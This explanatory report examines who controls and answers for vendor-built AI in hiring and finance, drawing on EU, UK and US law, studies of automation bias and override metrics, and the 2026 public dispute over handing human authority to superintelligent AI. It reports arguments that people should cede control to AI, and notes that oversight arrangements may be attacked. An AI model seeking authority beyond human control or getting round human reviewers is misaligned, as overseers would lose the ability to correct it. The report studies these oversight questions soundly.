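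Wraight reports that 40% of firms in the UK survey see critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern now, and 63% expect to within one to three years. The three largest providers of cloud services and computing power account for 79% of the relationships firms reported with such providers, so a firm's new AI vendor may run on the same company's computers as its old one.

The trade body techUK argues that financial firms don't need to own their technology to be "sovereign", provided they have capability, control and choice. It represents companies that sell such technology, but its argument holds for firms that meet those conditions. A firm with good tests, two workable alternatives and skilled staff has more control over a rented model than over one that a former employee built and nobody else understands. The survey's figures on knowledge and dependence suggest that many firms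 don't yet meet techUK's conditions.

### Who sets the limits on a purchased model?

Even a very powerful buyer may be unable to decide what a vendor's model will do. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) has been in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

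In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

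The government's concern is understandable because an army can't safely depend on a tool that its supplier might restrict or alter during a conflict. In a democracy, there is a good case for elected officials, rather than a company, deciding which lawful operations to carry out. Anthropic's position is also reasonable, because a company that builds a powerful system has some responsibility for what its customers do with it, and the people under surveillance have no say in the contract.

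The argument that the appeals court accepted would apply to almost any vendor AI, because nearly every vendor can influence the models it trains and updates. A buyer can control when a model changes by running one with downloadable weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) on its own computers. But the buyer then has to find and repair faults itself, and the original developer's training still shapes the answers.

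Few employers would have a dispute on this scale, but vendors set limits for them too. A screening vendor might refuse to let customers estimate applicants' health from gaps in their CVs, which reduces the employer's control but protects applicants. Whether a vendor's limits are good for people therefore depends on what the limits prevent, and a buyer should at least find out what they are before relying on the system.

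### When many employers use the same model

Each employer could test its AI carefully and still miss a problem that arises only because other employers use the same AI. Suppose a qualified person applies to five employers, and each employer's screening wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. For the table, also suppose that employers with the same model make identical decisions and that all other mistakes are independent.

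| Employers sharing one model | Qualified applicants rejected by all five, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Two | 16 |
| Three | 80 |
| Four | 400 |
| All five | 2,000 |

In every row, each employer wrongly rejects 2,000 of the 10,000 people, so its own records look the same whether the people it rejects find work with another employer or not at all.

The first row is too optimistic as a picture of hiring before AI, because recruiters share prejudices and often look for the same signs of quality. The last row is probably too pessimistic, since employers can give the same model different criteria. But employers that buy from different vendors may still get many of the same mistakes. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studied commercial systems for tasks such as recognising speech and images, and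 found that every available system misclassified some people's data. Improvements to individual systems mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly.

Language models have a similar problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies. If that pattern continues, better AI will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them will be repeated when the same applicant applies to another employer.

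Employers can lose as well. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that two firms can each have good reason to adopt the same more accurate algorithm, yet hire worse people overall than if both had kept their own less accurate methods. Firms that judge separately may notice good applicants the other overlooked, but when they share a ranking, the firm that chooses second gets no new information about the people who are left. A large enough gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of this second opinion.

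In finance, shared mistakes could spread from one firm to the whole system. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that AI is connecting firms more closely through common technologies and providers. If many lenders' models misread the same news, for example, they might all cut credit to the same businesses on the same day, and those businesses would then fail partly because of the cuts.

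The UK has begun to supervise some shared suppliers directly. The Treasury has designated four cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle) as critical third parties, and regulators were due to start overseeing them in July 2026. Wraight notes that this oversight is limited to resilience. It can help to keep a service running, but it may not catch a model that runs without interruption and wrongly refuses the same borrowers at a hundred banks.

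One advantage of sharing a model is that a single repair can correct an error for every customer at once, while changing the habits of recruiters at a hundred employers would take far longer. But somebody has to notice the error first. Each employer sees only its own rejection of an applicant, who receives several rejections without explanation. Often only the vendor has the records that would show every employer rejecting the same person, and it may have no reason to check them.

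## Who is answerable in law when a vendor's AI shapes a decision?

If a vendor's AI wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant might blame the vendor that built the system, the employer that used it, or the panel member who signed the decision. European, British and American law divide responsibility among these three differently, and each has changed since the start of 2026.

### When a score is already a decision

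The leading European ruling is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the CJEU, the European Union's highest court. It concerns SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors it used or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. A vendor that screens job applicants would probably also say that the hiring panel makes the decision.

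Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The CJEU compared the score with each part of this rule:

- It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as one example.
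- All sides accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was automated.
- The score had a significant effect because, according to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost every applicant whose score was too low.

The CJEU concluded that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. This remains true even if an employee at the lender later signs the refusal.

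The court also had a practical reason. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA wouldn't have made a decision. She couldn't get one from the lender either, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Companies could then avoid the rule by having one firm calculate the score and another issue the decision.

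Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful in the EU unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. According to Michalsons, a law firm, the case went back to the German court, which was to decide whether a national exemption covers SCHUFA.

The ruling depends heavily on the finding about refusals. A 2023 commentary in Verfassungsblog says it is less clear that a score is a decision, and notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. A lender that could show that its staff often approved people with low scores might get a different result.

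In the hiring panel's case, the reasoning applies better to the 195 applicants the AI filtered out than to the 5 it passed to the panel. Nobody read the 195 applications, so the AI's cut determined what happened to them. The panel interviewed the other 5, and even if it usually picks the top-ranked name, it may have reached that choice independently.

Whether the vendor would be answerable is less certain. SCHUFA was a *controller*, which means it decided why and how to use people's data. A screening vendor that only follows the employer's instructions is a *processor*, and the automated decision would probably be the employer's. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions* notes that the ruling extended Article 22 to service providers that generate scores, so a vendor with its own formula for "fit" is more likely to be answerable than one that applies the employer's criteria.

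### The EU AI Act's duties on vendors and employers

The GDPR gives rights to the person being judged, while the EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that supply or use "high-risk" AI, which includes tools for selecting job applicants. The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the vendor (the "provider") and the employer (the "deployer"). The table summarises the main duties in the official texts, the European Commission's *Article 14* and *Article 26*.

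| What the hiring panel needs | Vendor's duty (Article 14) | Employer's duty (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the system | Enable reviewers to understand its abilities and limits | Choose competent reviewers, and train and support them |
| Awareness of automation bias | Enable reviewers to remain aware of it | None that mentions this bias |
| Power to overrule the AI | Enable reviewers to disregard or reverse its output, or stop it | Give reviewers the authority to do so |
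| Warning of faults | Enable reviewers to monitor the system | Monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if it seems to present a serious risk |
| Suitable data | None in this article | Make sure the data are relevant and representative, where the employer controls them |

The employer must also tell applicants that it is using such a system on them. It must follow the vendor's instructions but can decide how to organise its own reviewers.

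A panel of five people offers no extra protection under these rules if all five sign the same AI summary. Article 14 requires two people to check a result separately only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. A list of names is also not enough to document oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often assume that an organisational chart does this.

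None of these duties applies to hiring tools yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the postponement took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline.

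Many existing tools could remain exempt for longer. A system already on the market on 2 December 2027 comes under the new rules only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using a tool it bought in November 2027, and the tool's vendor would have a reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that would make the tool easier to oversee.

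The same amendments weakened a duty that already applied to every provider and deployer. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support their staff's learning. The amendments also added fines for companies that fail to cooperate along the supply chain, which could help a screening vendor that needs information about the language model it rents from another company.

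Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the Act places the duty to address automation bias on the right party. They point out that the vendor must make reviewers aware of the bias, but the employer controls many of its causes, including workload, training and how far reviewers have to account for their decisions.

They also expect vendors to treat the duty as a requirement to notify people, and argue that courts should read it as requiring measures that work. Skitka's flight experiment supports their concern, because displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no reliable difference. A vendor that tries harder could go too far, for example by stressing the AI's possible errors so much that reviewers reject good advice.

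Enforcement will also be difficult. An authority can't prove automation bias from a single decision, because a reviewer who agreed with the AI may have thought it was right. The authority could compare reviewers' answers with the correct ones across many decisions, but in hiring nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated unless a person played a meaningful part in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

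The Act also made automated decisions easier to justify. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change, in force since 5 February 2026, as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. If the AI alone rejects an applicant, the employer must give the applicant information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

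The same Act has a different test for the intelligence services, which shows how much the word "meaningful" adds to the general test. For these services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. If a panel could reject the shortlist but never looks at it, the decision would not count as entirely automated, because the panel has formal authority. The general test also requires the panel to have used some of that authority.

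It is still unsettled how much human involvement is enough. In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, which also covers tools from outside vendors. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, human involvement has to be active and not tokenistic. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* adds that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* calls CV screening and candidate ranking a textbook example of automated decision-making, and says many organisations don't realise that their hiring tools bring the obligations attached to it. The government can also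 define meaningful human involvement by regulation.

The 195 filtered applicants would probably get the safeguards, because no one on the panel was involved in rejecting them. The four finalists who lost probably would not, because the panel interviewed them. The rule also gives employers an awkward incentive to add a brief human review. If an employee spends 90 seconds on each rejected file and the employer successfully argues that this review was meaningful, the applicants lose their right under these provisions to contest the result.

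EPIC, an American privacy organisation, objects to the draft on similar grounds. It fears a "massive loophole" where a person takes the action but relies only on the AI's conclusion. The ICO could close much of this loophole by treating such involvement as meaningless, but an applicant would still need evidence of what happened during those 90 seconds.

### What a contract can and can't change

The ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* says that contracts between developers and deployers "will not override the fact-based assessment" of who is a controller, so an employer can't settle the matter by having the vendor accept responsibility in writing. The assessment depends on who influences how the system uses people's data. If the vendor and the employer both do, they may be *joint controllers*, each with its own share of the duties. The ICO says it would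 also consider what information the deployer has and how much control the developer gives it. An employer that can't see or change how a model scores people could therefore have a weaker role in law than its contract implies.

Discrimination law gives the buyer less protection. Trowers & Hamlins, a law firm, warns that an employer may be liable under the UK's Equality Act if a recruitment tool it bought discriminates, and that courts are unlikely to accept "the system came from our supplier" as a defence. An employer that buys AI partly to shift blame may therefore still be liable.

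A contract can still determine who ends up paying. Suppose the hiring panel's employer has to pay a rejected applicant £30,000, and its contract makes the vendor reimburse 80% of such losses. The applicant can claim the full amount from the employer, which then recovers £24,000 from the vendor. Trowers & Hamlins also recommends rights to audit the vendor, to be told about significant model updates and to end the contract if the system proves biased. Small employers often lack the bargaining power to get such terms.

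### Mobley v. Workday

In the United States, the most important case on vendors' liability is still far from decided. Mobley, a job applicant, sued Workday, a large supplier of human resources software, alleging that its AI-based recommendation system disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability. His main theory is that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software, and so comes under the same anti-discrimination laws. He doesn't claim that Workday was his prospective employer (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025).

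A federal court in California allowed this theory to proceed. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the court did so partly to avoid loopholes in liability, and that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley's position. The CJEU had a similar concern about a gap between the firm that calculates and the firm that signs. Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that the court found it plausible that Workday's tools take part in hiring decisions. The court hasn't decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

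In May 2025, the court let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40, potentially millions. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* explains that the court relied on the applicants' allegation that they all faced a unified policy, the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen them. Workday can ask the court to reconsider once both sides have exchanged evidence. It could argue that applicants to different employers didn't face the same system, because some of its customers can switch features on or off.

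Workday has also argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over *disparate impact*, harm to a protected group from a practice that may look neutral. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken this view, but the California court disagreed. Bussing, an employment lawyer, summed up the effect of its March 2026 order as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

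The latest steps have also gone mostly against Workday. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that on 22 June 2026 the company failed to remove claims under California law. On 6 July, the judge refused to let it appeal immediately against the ruling on disparate impact. An appeals court could still reject the claim later, so vendors can't yet be sure whether they are liable.

The federal government has become less interested in such cases. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. The EEOC guidance on AI that supported Mobley's argument has also disappeared. Applicants can still sue, but they will have to gather the evidence and fund the case themselves.

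### Colorado starts again

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it.

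Colorado's old AI law would have required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law removes this duty and covers automated systems that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that people will be told when a company is using such a system, and will get an explanation after an unfavourable result, a right to correct their data, and meaningful human review.

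The change is a compromise. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes years of negotiation between groups that wanted more consumer protection and companies that feared heavy costs. Some of the companies warned that technology firms would avoid the state. The new law gives rejected applicants better ways to challenge a single decision, but does less to make anyone look for a pattern across thousands of decisions. An applicant who gets an explanation and a human review may never learn that the system rejects most people her age.

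Colorado's threshold could still cover more systems than the UK's test, because an AI can materially influence a decision in which people were also meaningfully involved. The law might therefore protect the four losing finalists as well as the 195. Courts haven't yet had to decide how much influence is "material".

### The moral crumple zone

The person nearest to a failure may take the blame whatever the law says about the companies. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator, who had limited control over what it did.

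One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it. The manufacturer already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft. The controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing, and the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation. News reports still concentrated on the pilots' confusion, and American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft even when software does most of the flying.

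Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses after a software error, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the operators had no way of knowing that the machine had failed, and because investigators had months to find the cause before the story became public. An operator is more likely to be blamed when she could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it.

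The chair of a hiring panel could easily be in that position. Suppose a newspaper reports that the employer has rejected nearly every applicant over 50. The chair signed each appointment, and the records show that she could have asked for more names. They may not show that doing so meant a two-week delay and an argument with her manager.

Elish's cases show how blame can settle on an operator, but not how often it does. She says her subject is public perception, not legal liability, though she expects perceptions to influence the law. The rules on AI described above mostly avoid making the panel member a crumple zone, because they put their main duties on companies. Unlike the aviation rule, Article 26 requires the employer to give the reviewer training, support and authority. But it also requires the employer to assign a reviewer, which gives an employer looking for a culprit someone to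 name. No rule on AI oversight stops the employer from disciplining the reviewer internally for a fault she couldn't have found.

### Does responsibility reach whoever could have prevented the harm?

The rules can be tested on three invented failures in the panel's work.

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it | Who is likely to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's model marks down older applicants | The vendor | The employer, and in the US perhaps the vendor too |
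| The employer allows 90 seconds to review each file | The employer | The employer, under the AI Act from December 2027 |
| A panel member ignores a candidate who says his licence has lapsed | The panel member | Usually the employer |

The match is worst in the first row. The employer could have tested the model for age bias, but the vendor chose the training data and could have corrected the fault for every customer at once. The third row is less of a problem than it looks, because the employer chose the panel member and can train or replace her.

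Vendors have a good argument against taking on much more legal responsibility. Only the deployer knows which job it is filling, which features it has switched on, how much time its reviewers have, and whether it is using the tool as the vendor intended. The vendor may never learn who got the job. CIPL (2024), a data policy think tank with corporate members, told the ICO that joint controllership "should not be the starting assumption" for generative AI and that responsibility should depend on the facts of each case. If vendors had to answer for every misuse, they might raise prices, refuse small customers or remove options that careful employers need.

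The argument is strong for faults that arise from how a customer uses the AI, but weak for faults in the model itself. Suppose 100 employers use the same screening tool, and a hidden fault will cost each of them $10,000 in compensation. An employer could find the fault with a $15,000 test, and the vendor could find and fix it for $150,000. If only the employers are liable, none of them will pay for a test that costs more than the compensation, and the fault will cost them $1 million in total. A vendor liable for that $1 million would spend the $150,000 to fix the fault.

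The employers could in principle get the same result by paying the vendor $1,500 each, or by insisting on a contract that makes the vendor cover their losses. But they would have to suspect the fault first, and the vendor is better placed to know about it. Suppose instead that one employer screens experienced engineers with a tool designed for graduates. That employer can avoid the harm by reading the instructions, whereas the vendor would have to keep checking on all 100 customers.

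Liability should therefore depend on the kind of fault. The AI Act comes closest to this by giving the vendor duties about design and the employer duties about use, although automation bias doesn't fit clearly under either. Mobley's theory would let applicants sue the vendor for a biased model without releasing the employers from liability. In the UK, the result depends on whether the vendor had enough influence to be a controller.

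All of this depends on someone being able to tell which kind of fault occurred. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection, and the vendor and the employer can each blame the other. The logs that the AI Act requires might show which fault it was, but employers need to keep them for only six months, and an age bias may take years to show up in the figures.

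## Which decisions should people keep, and what keeps them there?

The law can hold an employer or a vendor responsible for a decision, but it mostly doesn't settle whether a person should make that decision. People who keep every decision give up much of what AI could do for them, and their signing off on a decision protects nobody if they no longer have the time or skill to make it well.

### What counts in favour of keeping a decision

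If an AI makes fewer mistakes than people do, and everyone agrees on what a mistake is, a person who insists on deciding will make the results less accurate. Having the person review the AI's decisions instead may not help. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

High stakes alone don't favour either a person or an AI, though people often cite them as a reason to keep a decision. If a person is wrong in 10% of cases and an AI in 5%, the AI halves the expected loss whether a mistake costs $1,000 or $1 million. But higher stakes call for better evidence that the AI's error rate really is 5%. An AI that made five errors in 100 test cases could still have a true error rate of 11%, slightly worse than the person's. That risk may be acceptable for sorting email, but not for surgery.

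A mistake does less harm if someone can undo it. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, a trade article on human resources, recommends sorting decisions by how hard they are to undo, not by how routine they look, and giving AI more freedom with those that are easy to undo. But someone has to notice a mistake before anyone can undo it. Rejecting a job applicant is easy to reverse on paper, but the employer seldom learns that the rejection was wrong. Suppose a wrong rejection costs $10,000 if it stands and $500 if the employer corrects it in time. The average cost is $1,450 if the employer notices 90% of its wrong rejections, and $9,525 if it notices 5%. (These and the other hiring figures below are invented.)

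Some questions have no correct answer for an AI to find. Whether to prefer an experienced candidate or a promising beginner depends partly on what the employer thinks it owes its customers, its staff and people looking for a first job. An AI can describe the likely consequences, but the people who will answer for the choice have a strong claim to make it. The hiring panel could make it once, by agreeing before anyone applies how much experience should count, and the AI could then apply that rule to every application. Some conflicts between values will only show up in a particular application, so the panel should also be able to revise the rule.

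People affected by a decision also need someone who can hear their objections and change the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets two conditions for this kind of control. A system should respond to people's reasons ("tracking"), and its behaviour should lead back to a person who understood it and could influence it ("tracing"). The book's example of failure is a ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. The system did not respond to the constitutional commitment to food, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible for denying people food.

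A right to challenge a decision doesn't require a person to make the original decision. An AI could decide 1,000 applications, and a person could reconsider the 50 whose applicants object. This saves a lot of work, but the person's review helps only those who object, and applicants who never learn why they were unsuccessful have little basis for objecting.

These considerations favour letting AI decide where people agree on the aim, there is good evidence that the AI is accurate, and mistakes are found in time to correct them. The case for people keeping a decision is strongest where they disagree about the aim, or where mistakes are permanent or stay hidden.

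### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

AI companies have argued publicly about the same question on a much larger scale. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. They argue that if AI proves better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps unethical, for people to insist on control. Similarly, they say, people should drive much less if self-driving cars prove safer than human drivers.

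Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and that society would need time to adapt. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Critics told Axios that giving up some decisions could lead step by step to giving up free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. This objection applies even if AI would make better decisions, because people might reasonably want to govern themselves anyway, for the same reason that they might reject a competent dictator.

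Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he argued that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that the report had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that having AI govern society is "a terrible idea". He said he had mixed views on AI completing tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He would accept limits on AI that builds the next AI systems too autonomously, and on deployments that destroy jobs faster than people can adapt.

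Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans such as "human control" while building products that automate the same work. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei didn't address his previous remarks. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. As Castro reports, Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and all of these companies sell AI that makes or shapes decisions.

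The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined the argument five days later. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", because AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He proposed four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
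- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's concern was partly technical. The government's AI Security Institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

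This warning weakens the comparison with self-driving cars. Everyone wants fewer crashes, and a car's record over millions of miles is good evidence about its next trip, but the record of today's AI is much weaker evidence about a superintelligent system. Refusing to hand over a decision can still lead to deaths, so uncertainty is a reason to gather evidence and hand over decisions that people can later take back, rather than to refuse them all.

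Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but many cases fall between the two. A tool that screens applicants for one post is completing a task. If most employers in a city use the same tool, its criteria largely determine who works there, although nobody gave it authority to govern.

Burnham's principle doesn't require a person to make each decision, and his first guardrail would allow AI to do nearly everything as long as people could recognise its mistakes and intervene. The guardrail therefore depends heavily on whether human reviewers can do both.

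### Can reviewers do the job that oversight rules give them?

Ben Green, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms (Green 2021). The evidence suggests that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. By assuming they can, the policies legitimise flawed and controversial tools. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by promising that a person will check it, and if the algorithm then does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

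Green's own experiments support the first point. He and Chen (2019) gave people pretrial case files with and without an algorithm's risk score. Participants could not reliably judge the accuracy of the algorithm's predictions or their own.

In a larger experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions, which were closer to their own work, with recommendations from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases whichever AI they had, according to a conference abstract. They often rejected the AI's advice, but they didn't reject discriminatory advice more often than fair advice.

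This isn't surprising, because discrimination often appears only as a pattern across many decisions. A reviewer who sees the AI prefer one man to one woman can't tell whether it would have preferred the woman if their names had been swapped. Changing the AI had more effect, although the EU Policy Lab (2025), describing the same experiment, says the fair AI reduced gender bias in people's decisions but did not eliminate it.

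Green proposes moving the main responsibility from the reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight works, for example by testing reviewers in advance. The agency could go ahead only if the public reviewed and approved these justifications through a democratic process.

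Green judges whether an algorithm is appropriate by how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A human reviewer adds little if the decision follows clear rules and the algorithm applies them reliably. If the algorithm is unreliable, having a reviewer is a poor reason to use it anyway. The hardest cases are decisions that need discretion but where a good algorithm could still inform the person deciding.

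Other researchers accept much of this criticism but are more hopeful about reviewers. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that oversight is effective if it reduces risk, and that the system's design, the individual overseer and the working environment can each help or hinder it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) cites Green's warning that merely having overseers can create an illusion of control. It calls for clear roles and ways to measure how well oversight works, but acknowledges that such testing is difficult and that attackers might target the oversight arrangements themselves.

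A Polish case shows why the working environment matters. People Managing People recounts it from a brief by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined the support they received. Advisers could override the algorithm, but they had too many cases and too little training, and nobody had told them when an override was justified. Some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because each one attracted attention from more senior staff.

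Those advisers might have caught many errors if they'd had fewer cases and better managers. The Polish case therefore supports Green's claim that oversight fails in practice, but not the stronger claim that people are incapable of oversight. Gaudeul and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way, because nobody in an experiment fears a manager's reaction.

Green's alternative also has weaknesses. An agency could treat the written justification as a formality, just as it treated the reviewer. Evidence gathered before launch goes out of date when the vendor updates the model, and a majority of voters might approve a tool that harms a minority. A private employer has no voters to ask. But the central requirement, to rely on reviewers only after showing that they catch errors, would work just as well in a company, and it takes much less effort than a public vote.

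### Why override counts mislead

Suppose the employer uses its AI to recommend "interview" or "reject" for 1,000 applications, and the AI is wrong about 40 of them. Reviewers override 30 recommendations, of which 12 were wrong and 18 were right.

The reviewers correct 12 of the AI's 40 errors, a catch rate of 30%. They leave 28 in place and add 18 of their own, for a total of 46. The employer pays for the review and ends up with six more errors than if it had accepted every recommendation.

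A report to management might show only that reviewers overrode the AI 30 times, or in 3% of cases. The results could be very different with the same number of overrides.

| Overrides that corrected an error | Catch rate | Errors that reviewers added | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30 | 70 |
| 12 | 30% | 18 | 46 |
| 15 | 37.5% | 15 | 40 |
| 27 | 67.5% | 3 | 16 |

If an AI makes *E* errors and reviewers override it *o* times, *c* of them correctly, the final number of errors is *E* + *o* − 2*c*. Review therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. An employer that set its reviewers a target of 60 overrides could end up increasing errors.

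Counting all errors equally may be unfair to the reviewers. Suppose the 12 corrections rescued good applicants whom the AI had rejected, and the 18 mistaken overrides sent weaker applicants to an interview they failed. If losing a good applicant is more than 1.5 times as bad as holding an unnecessary interview, the reviewers did more good than harm, before counting their wages. The employer should decide how to weigh the two kinds of error before it sees the results.

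A low count of overrides is also ambiguous. People Managing People recommends counting overrides over six months, and suggests that a count of zero usually means people have authority only on paper. This is an easy check and a reasonable warning sign, but an AI that is wrong in 0.5% of cases has a 61% chance of making no errors in 100 decisions. The article also cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that scores the risk of repeated domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendation 95% of the time. We can't tell from that figure whether officers trust a good system or have stopped judging for themselves.

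A log of disagreements with the AI is more useful if reviewers record what they saw and why it changed their mind, as well as the number of disagreements. An experienced recruiter can then check all 30 overrides in a few hours and find that only 12 were right. An enterprise architect quoted in the article says that companies usually record the final outcome, but often not that someone disagreed with the AI.

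### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A log of overrides won't show the 28 errors that reviewers accepted. The employer could look for them by re-examining the other 970 files, but that would take nearly as much work as screening them again. It would take less work to plant test cases, which are applications with a known right answer and a deliberately wrong AI recommendation.

Suppose the employer mixes 100 such cases into the reviewers' ordinary work over several months, and the reviewers correct 30 of them. The estimated catch rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. With only 20 planted cases, the margin would be about 20 points, too wide to tell a poor team from a decent one.

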